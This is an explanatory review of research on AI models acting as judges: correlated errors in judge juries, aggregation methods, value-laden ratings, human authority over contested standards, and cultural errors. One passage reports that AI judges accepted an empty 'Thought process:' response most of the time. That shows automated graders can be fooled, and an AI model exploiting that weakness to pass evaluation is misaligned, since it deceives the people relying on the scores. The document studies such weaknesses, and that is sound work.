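| Chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The jury was never clearly better than its best member, and on three tests it was worse. In the main test, leaving out any one of six judges would have raised the majority's accuracy.

Using judges from different companies did not eliminate the correlation between them. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. A jury with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full jury of nine. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

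Kohli then tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone and weights the judges accordingly. In the main test it did slightly worse than a simple majority (70.7%). Weighting the judges by their known accuracy reached 72.2%. Across all four tests, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the real majority and a majority of independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on the explanations.

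#### Limits of the test

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs in the main test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. But 36 of the 51 came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of them no answer had the support of half the people. On such a pair, calling the judges wrong means only that they preferred a less popular answer.

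Contested questions do not explain the whole result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the jury was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the right answers do not depend on a crowd, it was worth 1.99. Accounting for finer levels of difficulty left at least two thirds of the accuracy gap unexplained on each of the three tests with human labels.

Kohli also estimated the effective number of votes for people. Ten human labels drawn at random from the hundred for each item were equivalent to 5.8 votes in the main test, 4.8 on the second set of text pairs and 4.0 on the explanations. Random draws are independent, so these figures fall below ten only because some items are more contested than others. The realistic standard for nine judges is therefore about 4 to 5.5 votes rather than nine. The AI judges reached 2.2 to 2.5 on the same items.

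This comparison can detect errors that AI judges share, but it favours people because the same crowd defines the correct answer. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading becomes the standard, so their error goes undetected and a judge that reads the sentence correctly counts as wrong.

#### Newer judges

The nine judges are now old, but newer ones gave similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three sources of human labels with 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. By the same formula, these juries were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes. Their majority vote beat the best single judge on one of the three tests.

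Li and colleagues also used a measure that needs no correct answer. If 60 of 100 people say that a sentence follows and 40 say that it does not, a jury of AI judges can try to reproduce that split. The 32 judges did this about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would. When the task was deciding whether online comments are toxic, a different jury of 32 matched only 1.5 people. The researchers extrapolated that, on the three original tests, the 32 judges had already reached 94% to 96% of the limit for an unlimited number of similar judges, so adding more would help little.

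These figures partly reflect the question format. Each judge gave only its best answer, so 32 judges that could all estimate the 60–40 split accurately would still have voted 32 to 0. Asking each judge to estimate the split might have produced a better result from the same models.

### Three agreements to report together

Tests like these need a known answer or a large crowd. Evaluators often have neither for qualities such as natural phrasing, and may take agreement among the AI judges as a sign that the scores are sound. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges rated 1,182 model answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life. They rated task quality (requirements that a rater can verify), linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content).

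The researchers recommend reporting three figures side by side: how well AI judges agree with each other, how well they agree with people, and how well people agree with each other. In the table, each figure is the average correlation between pairs of individual raters.

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Judge with human | Human with human | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
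| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as well as people did, but this doesn't show that they could replace people. If both groups were responding to the same quality, with the amount of random error that their internal correlations imply, a judge and a person should have correlated at about 0.36, the square root of the product of those correlations (0.356 × 0.357). They correlated at 0.207, so the judges must partly share a standard that people do not. On task quality, the same calculation gives an expected correlation of 0.50, and the actual correlation was much closer, at 0.418.

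All three figures have to come from pairs of individuals, because combined ratings are easier to match. When the judges were compared with the average of the three people, their correlation on task quality rose to 0.519, misleadingly above the human level of 0.474.

The three figures can show that AI judges and people apply different standards, but not whose standard is better. Speakers of a language are the natural authority on linguistic acceptability. But whether an answer contains invented facts is usually a factual question, although Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucination as a subjective criterion. When judges and people disagree about hallucinations, the judges may sometimes be right.

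The results also varied by language. Agreement among AI judges exceeded their agreement with people by 0.227 in Bengali, but by only 0.005 in Telugu. Some languages had as few as 60 answers, so the figures for individual languages are uncertain. The contrast between checkable and subjective criteria is also based on only one checkable criterion, although it held in all three subject areas.

#### What pooling and training changed

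Averaging several AI judges' scores helped more on some criteria than on others. The test compared both the judges and a held-out person with the average score of two other people. The correlations are reported as angles, where 0° means perfect agreement and 90° means none.

On task quality, a single judge was 60.7° from the other two people on average, and the held-out person was 56.4° from them. The average of two judges was closer than the person, at 55.5°. On linguistic acceptability, pooling all five judges reduced the angle from 75.4° to 67.6°, while the person was at 64.4°. An unlimited number of such judges would get no closer than an estimated 66.5°. For hallucinations, the estimated limit was 64.6°, against 63.8° for the person. Because the limit is extrapolated from five judges, that difference is too small to establish that pooling could never match the person. But the comparison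 favors the judges, because it compares a group of them with one person.

Training the judges on human ratings and preferences spread out their scores but brought their ordering of the answers only slightly closer to people's. In a second collection, of health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, three models' scores had about a third of the spread of human scores before this training and slightly more spread than human scores after it. Their average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

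A better method was to show a trained model some human-rated examples while it was judging. The model reached 0.184, compared with 0.123 for the much larger GPT-5.5. The researchers tried this on only one model family. The collection also merges its raters' scores into one, so there is no figure for how much the raters agreed, which would indicate how high a judge could have scored.

### What juries do achieve

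Juries are still useful. If one judge favours long answers and another favours numbered lists, a vote partly cancels these biases. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average and their majority vote was right 72% of the time, so the vote was better than a judge picked at random. With the 32 newer judges, the majority beat the average judge by 2.4 to 5.3 points. An evaluator needs correct answers to find out which judge is best, and without them a jury is safer.

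A jury of AI judges can be more accurate than a typical judge but less accurate than its best member, because the weaker members outvote the best one on questions that it alone gets right. Verga and colleagues popularised juries in 2024 with PoLL, a panel of smaller models that outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch found that none of their juries was significantly more accurate than the best judge in it.

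A jury of AI judges can sometimes outperform all its members even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check labels for online shopping data. Together they outperformed every individual judge, although their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing model.

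A jury of AI judges is least useful when every judge is the same model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), judges in juries that each used a single Qwen3 model had errors that correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest of these models was right 46.3% of the time on its own and 48.2% of the time as a jury of five. Judges from different model families still made correlated errors when they all used the same prompt.

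Choosing judges that differ from one another may improve a panel more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the seven most accurate of their 32 judges on one set of text pairs, then replaced the judges ranked first and fourth with those ranked 30th and last. The majority's accuracy rose by 1.1 points, because the two strong judges had mostly repeated the others' votes. However, the researchers chose the replacements using the same human labels on which they measured the gain, so the improvement on new questions might be smaller. The method also requires human labels.

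### Methods that allow for dependence

Researchers can change how they count the AI judges' votes instead of changing the panel of judges. A simple majority vote treats ten matching votes as ten separate pieces of evidence, but a method that has learned which judges tend to vote together can give some of those votes less weight.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, adapt a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets influence one another. Each judge j casts a vote Jⱼ of 0 or 1. For each possible correct answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

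exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. The value hⱼ reflects how readily judge j votes 1, and Wⱼₖ reflects how strongly judges j and k tend to vote 1 together. The method estimates these values from the votes alone, without knowing the correct answers. If the pairwise tendencies are the same whichever answer is correct, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the correlations. If the tendencies change with the correct answer, then which judges agree with each other is also evidence about what that answer is.

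Suppose judges approve sound messages by a loose majority, perhaps seven to three, but all vote the same way on faulty ones, usually to reject them but sometimes to approve them. Each judge is right more often than not, but a majority vote accepts every faulty message that they all approve, however many judges there are. A method that has learned this pattern would treat ten approvals out of ten as a warning, because sound messages rarely get them. The researchers prove that in cases like this, majority voting keeps making a fixed share of errors as more judges are added, while the best possible method's error rate falls to zero.

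With ten real judges, the method was right 91.2% of the time when judging whether a passage answers a question, compared with 80.4% for a simple majority vote. It was right 79.2% of the time on toxic comments, compared with 69.5% for the majority, and 80.1% on errors in summaries, compared with 56.1%. A weighted vote that ignored the correlations between judges reached 73.7% on the summaries, so only part of the gain there came from modelling those correlations.

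Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume in *CARE* that judges' scores reflect both an answer's quality and other influences that many judges share, such as a preference for longer answers. Their method for numerical scores starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of judges varies together when the other judges are held fixed. It splits this inverse into direct links between a few judges and the effects of a small number of hidden factors. It then treats the strongest factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it.

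On twelve datasets, this method or a variant for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences usually did better than the alternatives. At most, it cut error by 26.8% compared with a majority vote, but on the same dataset it cut error by only 9% compared with a simple average. In another test, the judges saw the correct answer and assessed a response that consisted only of the words "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted this empty response 67% of the time, and the method never did. When the response was a similar phrase, the method accepted it 39% of the time, compared with 57% for the majority vote. All the judges in the main experiments were small models.

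These results qualify Kohli's conclusion that no weighting could extract a third vote from the nine judges. The effective number of votes describes a plain average and does not limit how much information other methods can extract from the same votes. Kohli did not test either of the newer methods. But in these experiments, neither method was compared with the best single judge, which Kohli's jury failed to beat.

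A more basic problem is deciding which of the judges' shared factors represents quality. Zhao and colleagues normally assume it is the strongest. This was fairly reasonable for task quality in the Indian languages, where the strongest shared factor was 48° from the human scores. On the health answers it was 79° to 86° away, which made it almost unrelated to the human scores. Treating that factor as quality would mainly have recovered the judges' common preference. Where the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers. People then don't have to rate every answer, but their ratings still determine what the jury's scores mean.

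### What unanimity establishes

A unanimous vote is better evidence than a split one. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 9.1% were.

Split votes can therefore help to decide which pairs people should check. If people had reviewed only the pairs on which the judges disagreed, they would have read 68% of all pairs and covered about 90% of the majority's errors. They would have missed the other 29 errors, on which the judges were unanimous. No method of counting the votes on each pair could have identified these errors, because the judges were also unanimous on pairs they got right.

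Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because judges approve an answer when they miss a fault as well as when they check it successfully. *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often judges jointly miss errors in corrupted factual claims, and sends the riskiest approvals to be checked against evidence. This check doesn't necessarily need a person, since a timetable is a better source for a train's arrival time than a panel of AI judges or people.

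Whether a sentence sounds natural in Bengali cannot be looked up. Agreement among AI judges is therefore evidence of quality only if a sample of ratings by Bengali speakers has shown that the judges respond to the same thing the speakers do. A good result in another language, such as Telugu, is not enough. The sample also has to include answers on which the judges were unanimous.

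## Judgements that depend on values

Bengali speakers can judge whether a Bengali sentence sounds natural, but some ratings have no obvious group to settle them, because well-informed people disagree and can give good reasons. Suppose three raters have to decide whether a chatbot gave a balanced answer to a user who asked if their country should legalise assisted dying. The answer spends three paragraphs on personal choice and the relief of suffering. It spends one on the risk that disabled people will feel pressure to end their lives, and presents safeguards as the solution.

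Ana thinks the answer is balanced because it includes a main argument from each side. Ben disagrees because it gives one side three paragraphs and the other only one, and he thinks a moral question calls for equal space. Chloe doesn't mind the unequal length, but she objects that the answer treats disabled people's fears as a technical problem, when some opponents reject the practice however good the safeguards are.

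This is a value-laden judgement, meaning a rating that depends on how much weight to give different goods, where informed people disagree about the weights. It differs from factual uncertainty because, although the raters may not know how well safeguards have worked elsewhere, better evidence could settle that without answering Ben's and Chloe's objections. It also differs from taste, since a rater who likes short sentences doesn't think people who like long ones are mistaken, whereas Ben thinks Ana's standard is unfair to one side and can argue the point. A single score for overall quality often mixes values, factual uncertainty and taste.

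### The same verdict for different reasons

An AI judge may agree with people about which answers are balanced but have different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 500 short cases from ETHICS, an older collection of moral questions. Seven models and three people from a pool of five judged each case. They gave a verdict, such as whether an action is wrong or an excuse is reasonable, and in most types of case they also chose their reasons from a list. For a wrong action, they could pick one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect.

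The three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. Two people agreed with each other in 88% of cases, but this doesn't show that the models are as good as a person, because the comparison is again between agreement with a majority and agreement with one other person. If every case had three verdicts, 88% agreement between two people would mean that a person matched the majority about 94% of the time. That 94% overstates how well people do, since each person's own vote helps to form the majority.

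Agreement on the grounds was much lower. Where raters could choose several principles, the researchers measured Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both raters chose divided by the number at least one chose. If a person picks harm and respect and a model picks harm and justice, the overlap is 1/3. Where raters chose a single reason, the table shows how often they chose the same one.

| Grounds | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
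|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind a wrong action (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles behind a verdict on an excuse (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main reason for a verdict on an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason for a verdict on fairness (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The drop from 0.88 to 0.35 overstates the difference, because the two figures measure different things and even two people overlap by only 0.42. Models scored 0.03 to 0.10 lower than people. The leading models were strikingly similar to each other, overlapping by 0.687 on the principles behind a wrong action, so a jury of such models would give less varied moral reasons than a few people would.

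The differences also followed a pattern. In one case, a driver claims not to owe a toll because the car is stolen. Every person and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), and the leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%). People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in these cases, while models cited it much less. But five people with similar Central European backgrounds are weak evidence about people in general, and a model's stated grounds may not be what produced its verdict.

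When evaluators reach the same verdicts for different reasons, the difference does no harm as long as new cases resemble the ones they agreed on. It matters when those reasons lead to different verdicts on a new case. Suppose someone has promised to drive a friend to work, but says they can't because they have just lost their licence for drunk driving. A rater who asks whether the excuse bears on the promise would accept it, since the person is no longer allowed to drive, while a rater who reacts to the drunk driving would reject it.

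The same could happen with the answer on assisted dying. A judge that measures balance by length would fail it, and so would Chloe. If the developer then trained the model to give both sides equal space, the judge would pass the new answer, but Chloe might still fail it.

In another of the 500 cases, a seller claims he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable. The leading models gave the opposite verdict, perhaps because they required a more formal entitlement. But Machidon and colleagues did not test whether different grounds for a verdict predict disagreement on new cases, so the size of the risk is unknown. An evaluator could measure it by writing cases in which two common grounds lead to opposite verdicts.

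### What models can already do

Other evidence suggests that models are good at identifying moral considerations. MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, scores models' answers against rubrics written by philosophers, with 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma. Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, consider this comparison unfair because the philosophers listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models each wrote a single answer. They had models write rubrics too. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria, weighted by importance. The same models' answers had scored 68% to 72%.

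They also criticised the philosophers' wording. When a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion covered much the same point, answers met the model's version 89% of the time and the philosopher's 81%. The philosopher's version often included an extra condition. Under MoReBench's instructions, criteria should be ones that most good answers would meet, and 44% of the human criteria were too specific by that standard. Rewriting them raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

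AI judges did most of the checking in this study. One decided whether a model's rubric contained a philosopher's point, and others identified and rewrote the faulty criteria. If models share a blind spot about what matters morally, this design could hide it. Four small, old models covered 81% to 86% of the philosophers' criteria, which suggests that the task was easy or the judge lenient. Zhu and Lazar themselves point out that nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is below or above the human level without people's answers to the same dilemmas.

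Even so, the results are a good reason to consult a model when writing a rubric. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' (5,748 against 2,542, summed over eleven models). Nearly half of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the dilemma. General duties, and effects on careers and reputations, appeared more often among the philosophers' unique points. But a list of considerations doesn't determine how much each should count, so Ana, Ben and Chloe could agree on the list and still give different ratings.

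AI judges can also recognise which values an answer expresses. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as security and independence. GPT-4o then rated how strongly each response reflected each value, and three data science students also rated 150 of the responses. On average, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with a student's at 0.748, and two students' ratings correlated with each other at 0.760. The comparison is fair because both figures come from pairs of individual raters. Newer judges would probably do at least as well.

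A judge with this ability could report that the answer on assisted dying puts personal choice above the protection of vulnerable people. That report would not settle whether a balanced answer may do so, and the students did not rate anything like that question.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) goes further, concluding from a review of earlier studies that in subjective fields generally, well-prompted AI judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. But correlations can exaggerate this agreement. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test on European executives' decisions, DeepSeek V4-Pro's scores correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with each other. The researchers attribute this to DeepSeek's more extreme scores, which were too high for the best models and too low for the worst.

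### When more than one rating is correct

A rater might think that "balanced" and "unbalanced" are both reasonable ratings for the same item, depending on what balance means. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when an item lacks context or when the instructions leave a term partly undefined. It differs from disagreement between raters because one rater can accept two ratings. Most evaluations hide it by making raters pick a single option.

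Suppose 100 people rate the answer on assisted dying. Forty accept only "balanced", 30 accept only "unbalanced", and 30 accept both. If the people who accept both split evenly when they have to choose, the result is 55 to 45. A second group, in which 55 people accept only "balanced" and 45 accept only "unbalanced", would produce the same result. But 60 people in the first group accept "unbalanced", compared with 45 in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such groups unless the instructions tell raters what to pick when several ratings seem right.

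This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong AI judge. A judge might accept both ratings, as many people do, but always pick "balanced" when it has to choose one. It would then seem to disagree with people who accept the same two ratings. Across models, the probability that a judge that picked the unfavourable rating for a summary's fluency would also accept the favourable one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

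The researchers ranked eight AI judges of toxic comments. When the ranking used the single rating each person was forced to choose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh. When it counted every rating people would accept, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The second ranking is partly hypothetical because the existing data contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted another rating, and they tried a range of assumptions. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about these two models, which are also old, but it shows that the way an evaluator collects human ratings can change which judge looks best.

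Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use, or asking raters to mark every rating they find reasonable. In their experiments, having both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having them for all items. Whoever uses the ratings can then decide how to treat doubtful cases. One website might remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while another might remove only those that are toxic on every reasonable reading.

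#### What a majority label hides

AI judges also predict people's ratings less well when people disagree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Scores from AI judges and other automatic raters correlated much less with the average human rating on the answers people disagreed about most. Some of this drop is inevitable, because disagreement makes the average less precise and tends to pull it toward the middle of the scale, so even an excellent predictor would correlate with it less.

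The requests were also everyday ones, such as writing a metaphor about time, where many differences are matters of taste. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the better-known claim that models' answers are strikingly alike, but the three results it re-examines do not include these ratings.

A judge that predicts the majority perfectly can still misrepresent many people. Suppose 60% of a panel is secular and 40% is religious, and the two groups disagree on 30 of 100 answers. A judge that always sides with the secular members agrees with the majority on all 100 answers but agrees with the religious members on only 70. If the evaluator keeps only the majority labels, nobody can tell the 30 divided verdicts from the 70 unanimous ones.

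### How widely people's preferences differ

People's values affect which answers they prefer, even for ordinary requests. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as for writing help or travel recommendations, and picked one of four answers. One was a model's default answer, and the researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

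The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. For example, a traditional answer to a user struggling with a loss might appeal to their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

In all five countries, people overall preferred the balanced answers, but a substantial share leaned towards each of the four combinations of values. The 21 models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The models leaned this way less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

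People differ so much within each country that a few raters cannot represent it. Even a large, representative panel can give misleading results if the outputs it compares are all alike. When a model wrote four answers to the same request in the usual way, the set included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, so people who wanted such an answer usually could not have voted for it. Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

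They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 of the requests, the dataset has choices from at least ten people, so a researcher can compare an AI judge with the spread of those choices as well as with the majority.

The rise from 15% to 60% also suggests that models know about traditional values but rarely express them unless asked. An evaluator could therefore ask an AI judge to predict how religious and secular people would each rate an answer. Accurate predictions would show where the groups differ, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's ratings.

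### The argument from authority

The need for someone to make that decision leads to the argument from authority, the last of the three reasons for using people. It has four premises:

1. Some ratings depend on how to weigh goods that informed people weigh differently.
2. In these cases, neither the facts nor the rubric fully determines the rating, so whoever gives it chooses between ways of weighing.
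3. If the choice affects other people, someone entitled to make it for them should do so.
4. An AI judge has no such entitlement.

It follows that people who do have the entitlement should make the choice.

The survey supports the first premise, since people chose different answers even to everyday requests. The second holds only where the rubric leaves room for judgement. If the rubric requires equal space for both sides, the answer on assisted dying fails whether or not Ana agrees with the rule. The third premise doesn't cover private choices. For example, someone can use an AI judge to choose between drafts of a wedding speech without a panel's permission. The third premise is most convincing when one evaluation influences the answers that millions of people receive, as when a developer tests its chatbot for political bias.

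The fourth premise is true but can mislead, because an AI judge's ratings also reflect the decisions of the developers who trained it and the evaluator who selected it and wrote its prompt. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that using a model to settle contested terms moves power from publicly accountable people to those who design and deploy the model. The choice is therefore between people who influenced the rating indirectly, perhaps without ever considering assisted dying, and people who have a recognised responsibility to decide the question and can answer for their decision.

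#### Writing the standard and applying it

One reply is that people can delegate authority. A parliament passes a tax law and software calculates what each person owes, but no one thinks the software has taken over parliament's role. Similarly, a panel could adopt a rubric for balance and let an AI judge apply it to thousands of answers. If the rubric required a main argument from each side, at least a third of the text for each, and no verdict at the end, the judge would have little left to decide.

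Evaluators can also narrow the judge's discretion when a rubric is less precise. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two methods from American law. One gives the model principles for interpreting unclear rules, based on those that courts use. The other repeatedly rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous. Both showed initial promise in making models apply rules more consistently. But consistency alone does not make a reading legitimate, since a judge could consistently apply one that the panel would have rejected.

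The counterargument is that applying a standard to a contested case also means interpreting it. Suppose the rubric says that an answer must present each side's main argument fairly. The judge then has to decide whether it is fair to treat disabled people's fears as a problem that safeguards can solve, which is where Ana and Chloe disagree. The panel could add a rule about this, but the new rule would also have unclear limits. For example, a rubric that forbids harmful answers can specify that harm includes emotional harm, and still leave open whether a particular remark causes enough of it to break the rule.

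*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* calls it "normative smuggling" when a model settles a question of values by its own criteria and the result looks neutral. One of its examples is content moderation, where different models apply incompatible definitions of hate speech. *Judge AI* (2026) suggests that AI may be suitable as a judge in court only where rules can work mechanically and society broadly agrees that they should. Even then, human judges might review the AI's decisions in low-stakes disputes.

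Human raters and AI judges both have to interpret a rubric when they apply it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives three reasons to worry more about the models' interpretations. Models can apply one reading to a vast number of cases, people tend to treat their output as final, and they usually lack the procedures that let people challenge an institution's interpretation. A company could address the third problem by publishing its AI judge's decisions and letting a panel overturn them. The first is harder to fix. If a hundred raters read "fairly" differently, their ratings will at least show that the word is contested, whereas a single AI judge may apply one reading throughout without anyone noticing.

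Delegation can therefore work if the panel can find the contested cases and decide them itself. An AI judge can help by listing every rating it considers reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues suggest for human raters, but this will miss contested cases for which the judge lists only one rating. Adding more AI judges may not help much, because the leading models' moral grounds were similar in the study by Machidon and colleagues. The panel should therefore also rate a random sample of the cases that the judge treated as clear. If its members often disagree with each other about these cases, the rubric leaves more for the panel to decide than the judge's ratings suggest.

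## Judgements that depend on culture

People from a culture can immediately notice cultural faults that outsiders miss. This differs from the assisted dying example, where Ana, Ben and Chloe all understood the answer but disagreed about what balance requires. *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether AI judges can find cultural faults, gives two examples from stories that language models wrote. A story about Indonesia describes jasmine as a pleasant smell in the city, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. A story about Bangladesh places a character in a coffee shop, where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

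Jasmine does smell pleasant, and Bangladesh does have coffee shops, so a judge that looked only for false statements would pass both stories.

### Thin and thick errors

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a wink to explain the difference between thin and thick description. A thin description records only that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the movement meant, perhaps a secret signal, a flirtation or a parody of someone else's wink. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description central to the study of culture. *Culture in the Code* (2026) cites his account of cockfights in Bali, where an observer who notes only the surface sees economically irrational behaviour and misses its cultural logic.

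Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, applied the distinction to AI output. They held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, who wrote requests for images of their own cultures, assessed the results alone and then discussed them in groups. The participants objected to five kinds of fault:

- **Incorrectness:** the image got a real object wrong, such as the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
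- **Missingness:** something expected was absent. One participant noted that no image of Sri Lanka showed a beach, although the country is an island.
- **Lack of specificity:** a detail belonged to another group or region, such as clothing in a Pakistani scene that looked more Arab.
- **Incoherence:** real things appeared in a combination that does not occur, such as people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship.
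- **Connotation:** the image suggested something unwelcome. Many Pakistani men have beards, but when every man in the pictures had one, participants saw a Western stereotype.

An error in the shape of the Lotus Tower is a thin error, because an evaluator can check it against a photograph. Most of the other faults are thick cultural errors, which are problems of connotation, fit or missing context that members of a culture notice even though no stated fact is wrong.

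### How many errors AI judges find

*JuICE* adapted these categories to text. Three models wrote 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The responses about the United States were in English, and the rest were in English and the main local language. Another model then corrected the grammar so that simple mistakes would not dominate the evaluation.

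Two native speakers from a pool of 44 then read each response separately, marked any passage that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Two AI judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. Next, each native speaker checked the other's marks, and both checked the AI judges' marks. A passage stayed in the collection only if everyone who checked it agreed that it was an error. This left 7,470 errors, about seven per response, of which 40.5% were thick.

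The researchers used this collection to test ten AI judges, mostly newer ones. They counted a judge's mark as correct if it overlapped enough with an error in the collection, and scored the judges on precision, recall and F1. Suppose a story contains ten errors, and a judge marks eight passages, four of which match errors. Its precision, the share of its marks that are correct, is 4/8, or 0.5. Its recall, the share of the errors that it finds, is 4/10, or 0.4. F1 combines the two:

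F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A judge that marked every passage would have perfect recall but low precision, so its F1 would still be low.

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.51, with a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.50. Both may have had an advantage, because earlier models from the same companies helped to find the errors. For the errors that people had found, the highest recall was 0.48, by Gemini 3 Flash, so every judge missed more than half of them.

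Recall was lowest for thick errors. The table gives the range for the six judges with the highest F1.

| Type of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language mistake (thin) | The Indonesian word for soybeans, used for soy milk | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy (thin) | A degree course that the named university does not offer | 0.38–0.69 |
| Connotation (thick) | The scent of jasmine as a sign of peace | 0.25–0.55 |
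| Specificity (thick) | "Religious activities" treated as another term for Islamic study | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missing cultural context (thick) | A list of Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism | 0.19–0.31 |

Omissions are hard to mark because the missing words are not in the text. But judges also did worst on missing context when they only had to say whether a sentence contained an error, with a recall of 0.10 to 0.31.

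#### What people missed

The AI judges also found many errors that people had overlooked. In the first stage, people marked an average of 2.26 errors per response, GPT-5.1 marked 3.26 and Gemini 3 Pro marked 4.85. In the second stage, people accepted 84% to 93% of the AI judges' marks, depending on the country and language, but only 64% to 87% of each other's. They may have accepted some marks because the judge's explanation sounded convincing, but they probably also recognised real errors that they had missed.

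Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of those Gemini marked and 24.0% of those GPT marked. Gemini marked many more passages than people did, so it may have found as many thick errors. The results therefore show that people find many errors that AI judges miss, not that the judges cannot recognise thick errors.

#### Guidance in the prompt

The researchers also gave some judges definitions and examples of each error type. With both, the recall of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, rose from 0.34 to 0.39. It rose more on thick errors (6.8 percentage points) than on thin ones (4.5). But precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so F1 barely changed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, guidance raised recall on thick cultural errors by an average of 12 points, while F1 fell slightly.

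When the prompt contained only examples of thin errors, Gemma's recall fell for four of the five types of thick error. An evaluator who writes a prompt around factual mistakes may therefore make a judge less likely to detect other kinds of error.

#### Limits of the test

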